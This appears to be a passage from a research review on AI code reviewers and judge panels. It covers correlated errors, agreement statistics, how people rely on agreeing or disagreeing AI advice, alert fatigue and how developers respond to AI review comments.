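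Results are more encouraging when the second model looks for defects instead of voting on a verdict. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews did, and a cheaper Gemini model did no better than Claude. A second model therefore has to be capable as well as different.

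Of the errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found in Song's study, only 41% were found by both. The gain came from keeping every error that either reviewer found. A coordinator that kept only the errors both had found independently would have discarded the other 59%.

### Agreement rates and Cohen's kappa

Product pages and research papers often report how often reviewers agree, but raw agreement is hard to interpret. Two reviewers that each flag 10% of changes at random will agree on 82% of them, since both pass 81% and both flag 1%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

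kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer gives each verdict. The two random reviewers agree 82% of the time, which is no more than chance predicts, so their kappa is 0. Wu and colleagues found almost the same raw agreement, 82.5%, between their judges' labels and people's, but kappa was 0.81 because the judges and people were choosing among several labels and would seldom have matched by chance.

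A team can calculate kappa without knowing the correct answers, because kappa only measures whether reviewers give the same verdicts. It can't replace r in the formula for the effective number, since r measures whether reviewers make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that are nearly always right will have a high kappa even if they never make the same mistake.

Kappa also changes with the mix of cases. The reviewers in the first example have an error correlation of 0 by construction, but each pair would have a kappa of 0.36 on a test set where half the changes are defective and 0.10 on one where 5% are. Goel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by applying the chance correction to right and wrong answers. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so only agreement beyond that level suggests that they are similar.

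A team that wants r itself doesn't need a huge set of known answers. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items.

### Disagreement as a reason to call a person

A split vote can show which cases need a closer look, though it may not show who is right. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2019) proposed this before language models were used as reviewers. They paired an AI system with a second one trained for the same task, and called in a person whenever the two disagreed.

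In Fridman and colleagues' first test, two image classifiers gave different top answers on 23.3% of the images. If a person labelled all of those correctly, as the researchers assumed, the first classifier's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen images would lower it only to 19.3%. Disagreement was therefore a much better guide than chance, but it revealed just 58% of the first classifier's errors. On the rest, both classifiers gave the same wrong answer, so the person would not have checked those images.

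The second test compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a neural network trained on recordings of Autopilot driving. The size of the disagreement predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether the driver would take over or the car would hand back control within the next five seconds. Half the test periods included such a handover. Handovers are rarer in ordinary driving, so a larger share of alarms based on disagreement would be false.

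Kohli's results show a similar trade-off for language models. The panel's verdict was correct on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of those where at least one differed. A person who checked every item with any disagreement would have seen about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have had to check 68% of the items. Fewer judges, or more similar ones, would disagree less often, so the person would spend less time checking but miss more errors.

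Disagreement therefore works better as one of several reasons to call a person than as the only one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines it with other signals, including whether verdicts change when the input is slightly altered. The resulting risk score finds some errors even when the panel strongly agrees. A team can also have people check a random sample of the unanimous cases, which is the simplest way to find out how many errors the reviewers share.

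### When reviewers see the same things but choose differently

Sometimes neither side of a disagreement is mistaken. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated what AI judges notice from how much weight they give it. In the study, 21 judges chose the better response in 50,013 pairs. Each judge also compared the responses separately on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

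When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These averages include many attributes that may hardly have affected the choice, so Cao and colleagues also looked at cases where two judges had clear opinions on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

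In one example, 19 judges compared two responses to a user who asked for a home workout. Eight preferred the first response and 11 preferred the second. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. They disagreed about which quality mattered more.

Judges agreed less about correctness. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. The study used mostly chatbot answers, where taste matters a lot. Code review depends more on correctness, so a larger share of its disagreements is probably about facts.

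An interface can help the owner tell whether reviewers disagree about the facts or about what matters if each reviewer reports its separate judgements as well as its verdict. If the three AI judges in the refund example agree about what the code does when a customer asks twice but give different verdicts, they disagree about what matters.

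## How do people react when they see AI advisers agree or disagree?

Nine AI judges may provide only about as much information as two independent ones, but someone who sees nine matching verdicts can't tell that from the screen. Several experiments have measured what people do in that position. In most of them, members of the public make a quick yes-or-no judgement with advice from an AI that is often wrong, and the researchers record when they follow it. In some, people relied on agreement even when it was no sign that the advice was right. Disagreement made people more cautious in some experiments and had no effect in another, and it seldom helped them work out who was right.

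### Two measures of reliance

Accuracy alone can't show whether an interface helps people judge advice. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, therefore asked for each person's own answer first, then showed the AI's advice and asked for a final answer. They used two measures, both based on cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

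- **Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative positive self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose someone disagrees with the AI on 18 cases, and the AI is right on 10 of them and the person on the other eight. If the person switches to the AI's answer on seven of the 10, their RAIR is 0.70. If they keep their own answer on two of the eight, their RSR is 0.25. A low RAIR means the person relies on the AI too little, and a low RSR means they rely on it too much. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who always ignores it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

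Suppose a new display leads the same person to switch to the AI's answer in nine of the 10 cases and keep their own in only one of the eight. They now get 10 of the 18 cases right instead of nine. Their accuracy has improved, but their RSR has halved because they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. A display that helped them tell good advice from bad would raise one measure without lowering the other.

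### Panels of one, three or five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple statistical model that got exactly 70% of the cases right, and each prediction came with a short written reason. People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

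On two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Each combination of task and panel size had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed small effects.

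How far the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. When they disagreed, Tsuchiya and Baba treated the majority's answer as the advice:

| AIs that agreed | Income (RAIR / RSR) | Reoffending (RAIR / RSR) | Dating (RAIR / RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.32 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.65 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.99 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.44 |
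| 4 of 5 | 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.62 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.67 |

In the income task with three AIs, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs agreed on a wrong one, but 60% of the time when one of the three dissented. But dissent also made people about half as likely to accept a correction when the majority was right.

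With five AIs, the benefit of one dissenter is less clear. On the reoffending task, people who initially disagreed with the panel switched to its answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 38% of the time when one AI dissented. Their final answers in these cases were right 67% of the time with a unanimous panel and 37% of the time with one dissenter. RSR did not change significantly on any task when one of the five dissented. The averages are also uncertain, because each person saw few cases in which they had been right and a nearly unanimous panel was wrong.

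When the panel split three to two, advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks, and their confidence fell on two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from conflicting opinions. Advice from a bare majority is also weaker than unanimous advice, so people may have had less to gain from following it even if they weren't confused.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, even though Tsuchiya and Baba say that unanimity fostered overreliance. Unanimous panels were right more often, and people who followed them usually benefited. It's hard to tell how much of the effect was social pressure. One participant wrote that after repeated opposing views "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", which could describe conformity or a reasonable way to count evidence. People reported little pressure, an average of 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale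 from 0 to 6. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AIs more intelligent, switched more often, but only three of the 12 correlations for panels of three or five were significant.

In a second study, 88 more people saw three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

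*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that when people discussed social questions with AI agents, their opinions shifted further towards the views of several agents than towards those of one. People also felt more pressure to conform with several agents, especially when the agents disagreed with them. Younger participants were more susceptible. The questions had no correct answers, so the shift can't be classed as overreliance.

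### Agreement that carries no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would still follow agreement when it did not indicate accuracy. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. The participants were not professionals but had bought or assessed used cars. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

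Everyone saw the listing and an overall AI verdict on the price. Half also saw two partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. GPT-5.1 produced all three verdicts in separate runs. The researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the partial verdicts agreed or conflicted.

| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
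|---|---|---|
| **Partial verdicts agreed** | | |
| People followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| People overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Partial verdicts conflicted** | | |
| People followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| People overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, when they could see that the partial verdicts agreed. Seeing a conflict between the verdicts did not change how they behaved. Neither display helped them tell good advice from bad.

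Visible agreement still raised accuracy on those listings by 3.8 percentage points, because the AI was right more often than the people. In every 100 such listings, people gained about seven correct decisions by following good advice and lost about three by failing to override bad advice. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same shift in behaviour would have lowered accuracy. The average accuracy of the four groups ranged from 62% to 67%, which was below that of the AI alone.

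Half the participants also saw written explanations of the verdicts. The explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but again mainly because people followed the AI more. They did not detectably help people catch errors.

This experiment resembles a review interface that shows the coordinator's verdict alongside the reviewers' separate results. An overall verdict may have made the conflict look settled, though the experiment didn't test that. Mishra and colleagues offer two other possible reasons, which are that the interface did not explain what a conflict meant, and that people may not have taken disagreement from the photograph-based verdict seriously because that verdict tended to favour a reasonable price.

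Mishra and colleagues make three design suggestions:

- Show the partial verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't give false reassurance.
- Tell people what a conflict means for the reliability of the overall verdict.
- Explain why the partial verdicts conflict, instead of giving a separate argument for each one.

The experiment tested none of these. The first might work only for a while, since people could learn that a single verdict means the parts agreed. The second requires developers to measure whether conflicts predict errors in their own systems. The third addresses a clear weakness in the experiment's explanations. One explanation discussed only the photographs and the other only the specifications, so neither dealt with the opposing case. However, Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding each model's reasons to a simple warning of disagreement could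 increase overreliance.

### A second opinion that contradicts the first

An earlier set of experiments found that disagreement did change people's decisions. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI gave its answer for each review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw a second opinion from crowd workers who had judged the same reviews earlier. Depending on the group, these second opinions agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

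In the first experiment, with 428 people, every kind of second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) but more likely to reject its correct ones (underreliance). In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about six. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. If those changes held for other AIs, second opinions would improve decisions when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time and make them worse when it was right more often.

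The three groups also differed in how well a disagreement predicted that the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong about 43% of the time when workers who usually agreed with it contradicted it, well above its usual 25%. That figure was only about 26% when the contradiction came from workers who usually disagreed with it, so their disagreement was almost useless as a warning. Yet people reduced their reliance on the AI by similar amounts in both groups. They apparently treated any contradiction as a reason for doubt, without considering how informative it was.

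In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues labelled the same second opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label made no significant difference to reliance. This suggests that people respond to the contradiction more than to its source. However, the "AI" opinions came from people, and a real second model would make different mistakes.

The third experiment let 336 people request a second opinion when they wanted one. Only a little over a third of those with the option did, and they were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong. Lu and colleagues compared 31 people who had requested opinions from the high-agreement workers with similar people who had no access to those opinions. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% in the other group, and did not reject significantly more of its correct ones. This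 is the most encouraging result in the study, but people chose for themselves whether to ask, and the improvement in overall accuracy was not significant.

Lu and colleagues suspect that people used disagreement as a shortcut for judging the AI instead of examining each review. The timings support this. The first experiment contained 20 reviews of 280 to 300 words each, and the median participant finished it in 176 seconds. That is less than nine seconds per review, far too little time to read them properly.

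A second opinion may be more useful if it includes an argument. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people tried to identify deceptive reviews, with no direct way to check their answers. Showing them an explanation that argued against the model's prediction reduced their overreliance on the model. The study covered only one task and used examples that were difficult for the model, so it doesn't show that opposing arguments help in general.

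### Contradictions from a single model

An AI's statements can also contradict each other. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. These contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

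These contradictions arose naturally in three of the 12 wrong explanations, and none of the explanations for correct answers had any. The experiment therefore can't show whether an inconsistency would also lead people to reject correct answers, or fully separate the effect of the contradictions from that of the three questions they appeared in.

The links to sources were more useful. When answers had no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time when links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who check sources may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

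Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested how people react to seeing several answers from the same model. Each of the 19 university participants considered one question with three displays: a single GPT-4 response, ten responses, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. The display had no significant overall effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed. The study was too small to rule out an effect, and it didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

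In the interviews, several people took repeated answers as evidence of accuracy, and one said that if the main answer stayed the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". This is risky because a model can repeat a mistake. One puzzle was to work out which of three girls had an elder brother. In a set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight began by naming a girl who was the oldest child in her family, and so had no elder brother.

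When the answers differed, one participant concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, while another thought the variety showed that it knew a lot. Participants were more willing to accept different answers when they had asked for advice about work-life balance, where more than one answer could be reasonable.

### Why the results differ

The main experiments differed in ways that could account for much of the conflict between their results:

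| Study | Did disagreement predict an AI error? | Feedback on answers | What explained the conflict? | Could people check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Yes | Only in three practice cases | Each AI gave its own reason | No, they had to predict |
| Mishra and colleagues | No, by design | None | Nothing, or a separate reason for each verdict | Partly, from the listing |
| Lu and colleagues | In some groups | None described | Nothing | Yes, by reading the review |
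| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Yes, in the examples used | None | The contradiction was visible in the text | Yes, when the answer had links |

Caution in response to disagreement helps only if disagreement predicts errors, but people may not know how well it does, so their behavior doesn't depend on it. Lu and colleagues' participants reacted about as strongly to nearly worthless disagreements as to informative ones, and Mishra and colleagues' participants trusted uninformative agreement. Feedback could correct these habits, but nobody in these experiments received enough of it to learn which signals to trust.

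The form of the conflict probably matters too. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the second opinion directly contradicted the AI's advice, so people had to choose between them. In the car experiment, people could accept an overall verdict without choosing between its parts. With the contradiction about Brazil, a reader could see from two numbers that the answer was wrong. Knowing that two advisers disagree gives people a reason to hesitate, but they need more specific information to decide which one is right.

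People can use that information only if they have the means and time to check it. Nobody in Tsuchiya and Baba's study could find out whether a defendant would reoffend. The film reviews contained the evidence needed, but most participants barely had time to read them. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, links to sources gave people an independent way to check an answer, and people with links accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

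People's reactions also depend on the kind of question. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that, on factual questions, a majority of agreeing agents changed people's opinions faster and further than a minority did. Midway through the discussion, the majority had also raised people's confidence by about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations more than the minority had. The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

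On such questions, people may even prefer an adviser that disagrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. In 40% of choices, people preferred to consult the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite decision, a larger share than for either adviser whose recommendation fitted their values. An owner may likewise find a dissenting verdict useful if it starts from a requirement the owner cares about.

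### What these experiments say about expert owners

The participants were mostly laypeople making small, one-off decisions, while an owner may know the software well and is responsible for the result. Unlike the participants, an owner can also run a test, open the code or ask a reviewer for more evidence instead of just choosing whom to trust.

Expertise might make people more willing to reject bad advice. In the car experiment, participants who knew more about cars overrode the AI's wrong verdicts more often. However, the experiment excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so it only compared amateurs with each other. It doesn't show how an experienced engineer would react to three AI reviewers that all approve a change.

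Medicine offers guidance for experts but less direct evidence of how they behave. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined groups of AI agents that discuss medical cases. It advises clinicians to treat a later agent's agreement as a second opinion only if that agent has re-examined the source material and added something new, such as fresh evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. It also recommends showing clinicians unresolved conflicts instead of merging them into a consensus. It says clinicians shouldn't trust an agent more because of a specialist label, such as "radiologist", unless its reasoning shows the relevant expertise. An audit of AI discussions can support this advice, but finding out whether clinicians follow it would require an experiment with them.

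An owner also works with the same reviewers for months, so they may learn, for example, that the security agent's lone objections are usually right and the documentation agent's usually aren't. But the feedback is slow and incomplete, because a defect may surface weeks after a merge and an owner who rejects a sound change may never find out that it was sound. The experiments were too short to show whether people can learn from such experience.

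The size of these effects probably won't carry over to code review. It varied by task even within Tsuchiya and Baba's study, where people who started out wrong accepted a correct answer from a unanimous panel of five 99% of the time on the income task but only 63% on the dating task. Defects may also be much rarer in an owner's work than errors were in these tasks. Half the car prices were too high, but an owner may approve dozens of sound changes for every defective one and come to expect agreement.

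Like the laypeople, owners may be short of time. Someone who spends nine seconds on a film review uses the second opinion as a shortcut, and an owner with ten minutes to review a large code change has a similar reason to do so. In the refund example, a hurried owner could feel reassured on seeing that the tests and the correctness agent both passed the change, even if neither had tried a repeated request. The security agent's warning might make the same owner hesitate without helping them decide, unless it came with a test they could run.

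## Why do people ignore warnings, and how many can they use?

The security agent's warning about double refunds only helps if the owner acts on it, and that depends partly on how often the agent's earlier warnings were right. People who get many false alarms start ignoring alarms, which is sometimes a mistake but can also be the best use of their time.

### What a warning is worth

The *positive predictive value* of a reviewer's warnings is the share that turn out to be true:

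positive predictive value = true warnings / all warnings

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 changes, 20 of which have a serious defect. It catches 90% of the defective changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That makes 18 true warnings and 49 false ones, so 27% of the 67 warnings are true (the positive predictive value). An owner who spends ten minutes on each warning will work for about 11 hours and find a real defect every 37 minutes on average. Anthropic's main repository reached 30,000 changes a day, and at that volume the same rates would produce about 2,000 warnings a day.

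Because defects are so rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if a reviewer caught all 20, only 29% of its flags would be correct. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of sound changes raises the share to about 65%, and the owner then finds a real defect every 15 minutes.

The value also rises with the share of defective changes, so the same reviewer can seem dependable in one part of the code and useless in another.

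### What silence is worth

The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged cases that are sound. In the example, 931 of the 933 changes the reviewer doesn't flag are sound, or 99.8%. That figure is high mainly because 98% of all the changes were sound to begin with.

Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, are wrong even though they pass the benchmark's official tests. If the owner used Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort as a reviewer and accepted only the patches it passed, the share of wrong ones would fall to 9.1%, or one in 11. If half the incoming patches were wrong, a third of the accepted ones would be wrong.

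Silence is even weaker evidence that a reviewer has noticed everything worth raising. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 339 agent-written changes with reference solutions and used a model to write 882 comments that a good reviewer might make. Reviewing agents that saw the change and the surrounding code made 23% of these comments. Giving them the coding agent's work log, in the most useful format tested, raised that to 30%. Because a model wrote the comments, some may raise points that few owners would care about.

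Review tools also miss more problems in larger changes. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tracks commercial review tools on public GitHub projects. A score that combines accuracy and coverage was nearly 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because of lower coverage. A lack of warnings is therefore least informative for large changes, which an owner is also least able to read in full.

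### When ignoring alarms makes sense

Alarm researchers distinguish two ways people depend on alarms. *Compliance* is acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance on silence* is doing nothing when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults mainly reduce reliance on silence.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond to alarms in four experiments with 256 students. Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while deciding which containers of product to rework. An alarm flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. Different groups had alarms with positive predictive values (the share of alarms that are correct) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, set by varying only how common bad containers were. Participants practised with feedback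 and then learned the true figures. The penalty for reworking a good container was the same as for letting a bad one through.

In the first experiment, people had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time acted on only about 16% of them, while the 70% and 90% groups acted on nearly all of theirs. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. That was sensible when fewer than half the alarms were true, because people couldn't tell which ones were true, and ignoring a true alarm was as bad as acting on a false one. It also left them more time for the ordering task. Another 16 acted on some alarms and ignored others, which led to more wrong decisions than ignoring them all would have.

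The second experiment let people look at the underlying data, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. With this option, people almost never ignored alarms. Even in the 10% group, people checked most alarms, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. The 90% group did worse, at 87%, because people often acted without checking. Checking took time from other work. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, people completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 when they couldn't check.

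In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less often. The heavier workload in the fourth experiment, which added another task, had a larger effect. Three of the 12 people in the 10% group went back to ignoring more than nine alarms in ten, even though they could check them. The 70% group acted on most alarms without checking. Checking was still the most common response only in the 30% and 50% groups.

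The extra task also made people less likely to look for missed faults. In the second experiment, people hardly ever checked containers without an alarm when 2% of those were bad, but checked about 40% of them when 7% were bad. The extra task reduced that 40% to about 9%.

Checking a finding in a code review usually takes minutes, and the answer may still be unclear, so owners will probably be less willing to check than these students were. A finding with a test the owner can run is closer to the second experiment than one with only a paragraph of argument.

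### False alarms that did little harm

Two other experiments show that a system with more false alarms can produce better decisions. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alert that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another 12 had one that made four false alarms for every miss. The second group was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic and also steered more accurately.

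The pilots could see the traffic for themselves, and about 70% of the second group's alerts were true. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement, and they warn against assuming it would hold when most alerts are false.

*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), a master's thesis, tested a much higher rate of false alarms. In the study, 51 people sorted alerts from a simulated system for detecting network attacks. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 96% were. People in the 96% group recognised nearly all the real attacks, compared with about 90% in the other group, but they were slower, and more of the alerts they classed as attacks were harmless.

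The 96% group may have made more mistakes mostly because it saw more harmless alerts, since both groups recognised these about equally well. Because participants had to classify the alerts they saw, the experiment tested whether people can recognise a real attack among false alarms, but not whether they would keep opening the alerts after months at work. The university's own system raised about 100 alarms a day, while real incidents numbered two to four.

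### Alert fatigue at work

Doctors dismiss most of the messages their record systems show them, and *alert fatigue* is the usual explanation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, where people get more messages than they can sort through. The other is desensitisation, where a message loses its effect as people get used to seeing it.

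The data came from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits they handled made no detectable difference. These results fit the overload explanation and suggest that the burden comes more from the reminders in each visit than from the number of visits.

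The study found no sign of desensitisation to six new reminders, as acceptance did not gradually decline. But this part of the study covered only 46 clinicians. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused clinicians to accept fewer. Sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave clinicians less time for each one. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of conditions patients had, but that may not account for the whole difference. One result points the other way, since clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more of the reminders. No one judged which of the million or so messages clinicians should have accepted, so some of the refusals were probably correct.

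Repeated warnings are still a good place to start cutting, because removing them loses little information. AI reviewers that run again after every update can easily repeat a warning. An interface can mark an unfixed finding as old instead of presenting it as a new warning each time.

### What developers do with AI comments

Several studies have recorded how developers respond to AI reviewers, but each measures something different. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply from a developer. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, passed 7.3% to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%. Rejection did not always mean that the comment was wrong:

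| Reason for rejecting a comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had accepted the weakness on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred to write it differently | 18.3% |
| The comment went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

About 24% of all the comments described problems that didn't exist. So up to 76% could have been factually correct, but only 36% led to action. For example, an owner who has deliberately kept a prototype simple will see a correct comment about missing error handling as noise.

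Developers replied to only 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit posted in the same projects. They may reply more often when they disagree, since someone who agrees can just fix the code. The data end in September 2025, and the share of accepted comments had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often comments were marked as resolved. Across 54,713 comments in open-source Python projects, the share was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex. These figures are not acceptance rates, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. Some unresolved comments were also useful, since developers had accepted 114 of the 470 in a sample of those with replies.

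Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had a reply. For the rest, it is impossible to tell whether the developer disagreed with the comment or never read it. A team that wants to know how useful its warnings are needs to record which of these happened.

Zhang and colleagues compared AI review suggestions with the changes developers made afterwards. More than half of the 518,000 merged pull requests they collected showed no human activity after the AI review. They excluded those and found that developers acted on 75.5% of the best-scoring tool's suggestions. Tools that commented more found more of the problems that developers later fixed, but developers ignored a larger share of their suggestions. Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

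Whether developers act on a comment is only a rough sign of whether it was right. Experts who judged 150 of the comments without seeing how developers had responded found that 60.7% identified real issues. Tools whose comments more often identified real issues also tended to have more of their suggestions acted on.

The form of a comment also predicts whether developers act on it. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was a suggested code change they could apply directly, and that developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers more often addressed short comments and those containing more code. A ready-made fix is easy to accept even when it is wrong, so these results don't show how to help developers make good decisions.

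Instructions specific to a team or repository could give AI reviewers better information about the project and prevent many comments about deliberate trade-offs and matters of taste. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of developers used such instructions to make AI reviews more precise. But developers' most common complaint was about incomplete comments, which 54% encountered at least half the time. Shortening comments could make this problem worse unless the details remain available.

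### Separating likely warnings from unlikely ones

A system can also keep its weaker warnings but label them as less likely to be true. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students on a similar chemical-plant task, with no way to check an alert. Every version of the system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, but some versions divided them into levels:

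| System | Alert | Number | Share that were true | Number people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Weaker warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came entirely from fewer unnecessary repairs, and people missed about as many bad containers as with one level. With two levels, the 52 warnings covered about 15 of the 29 bad containers that triggered an alert. People acted on only 12 of the 52 warnings, so they must have let some of those 15 containers through.

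An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers had a similar result. People acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings when the system had both levels, and on about 70% of alerts when it had only one. Labels direct people's attention to the likely problems, but people then ignore most of the others, even if many of those are real.

Wickens and Colcombe also tested a graded alert with two levels and found no overall benefit. With some versions, the pilots responded more slowly or steered less accurately. Grading may have added little because the pilots could judge the traffic themselves. Manzey and colleagues likewise recommend graded alarms mainly for people who have no other information.

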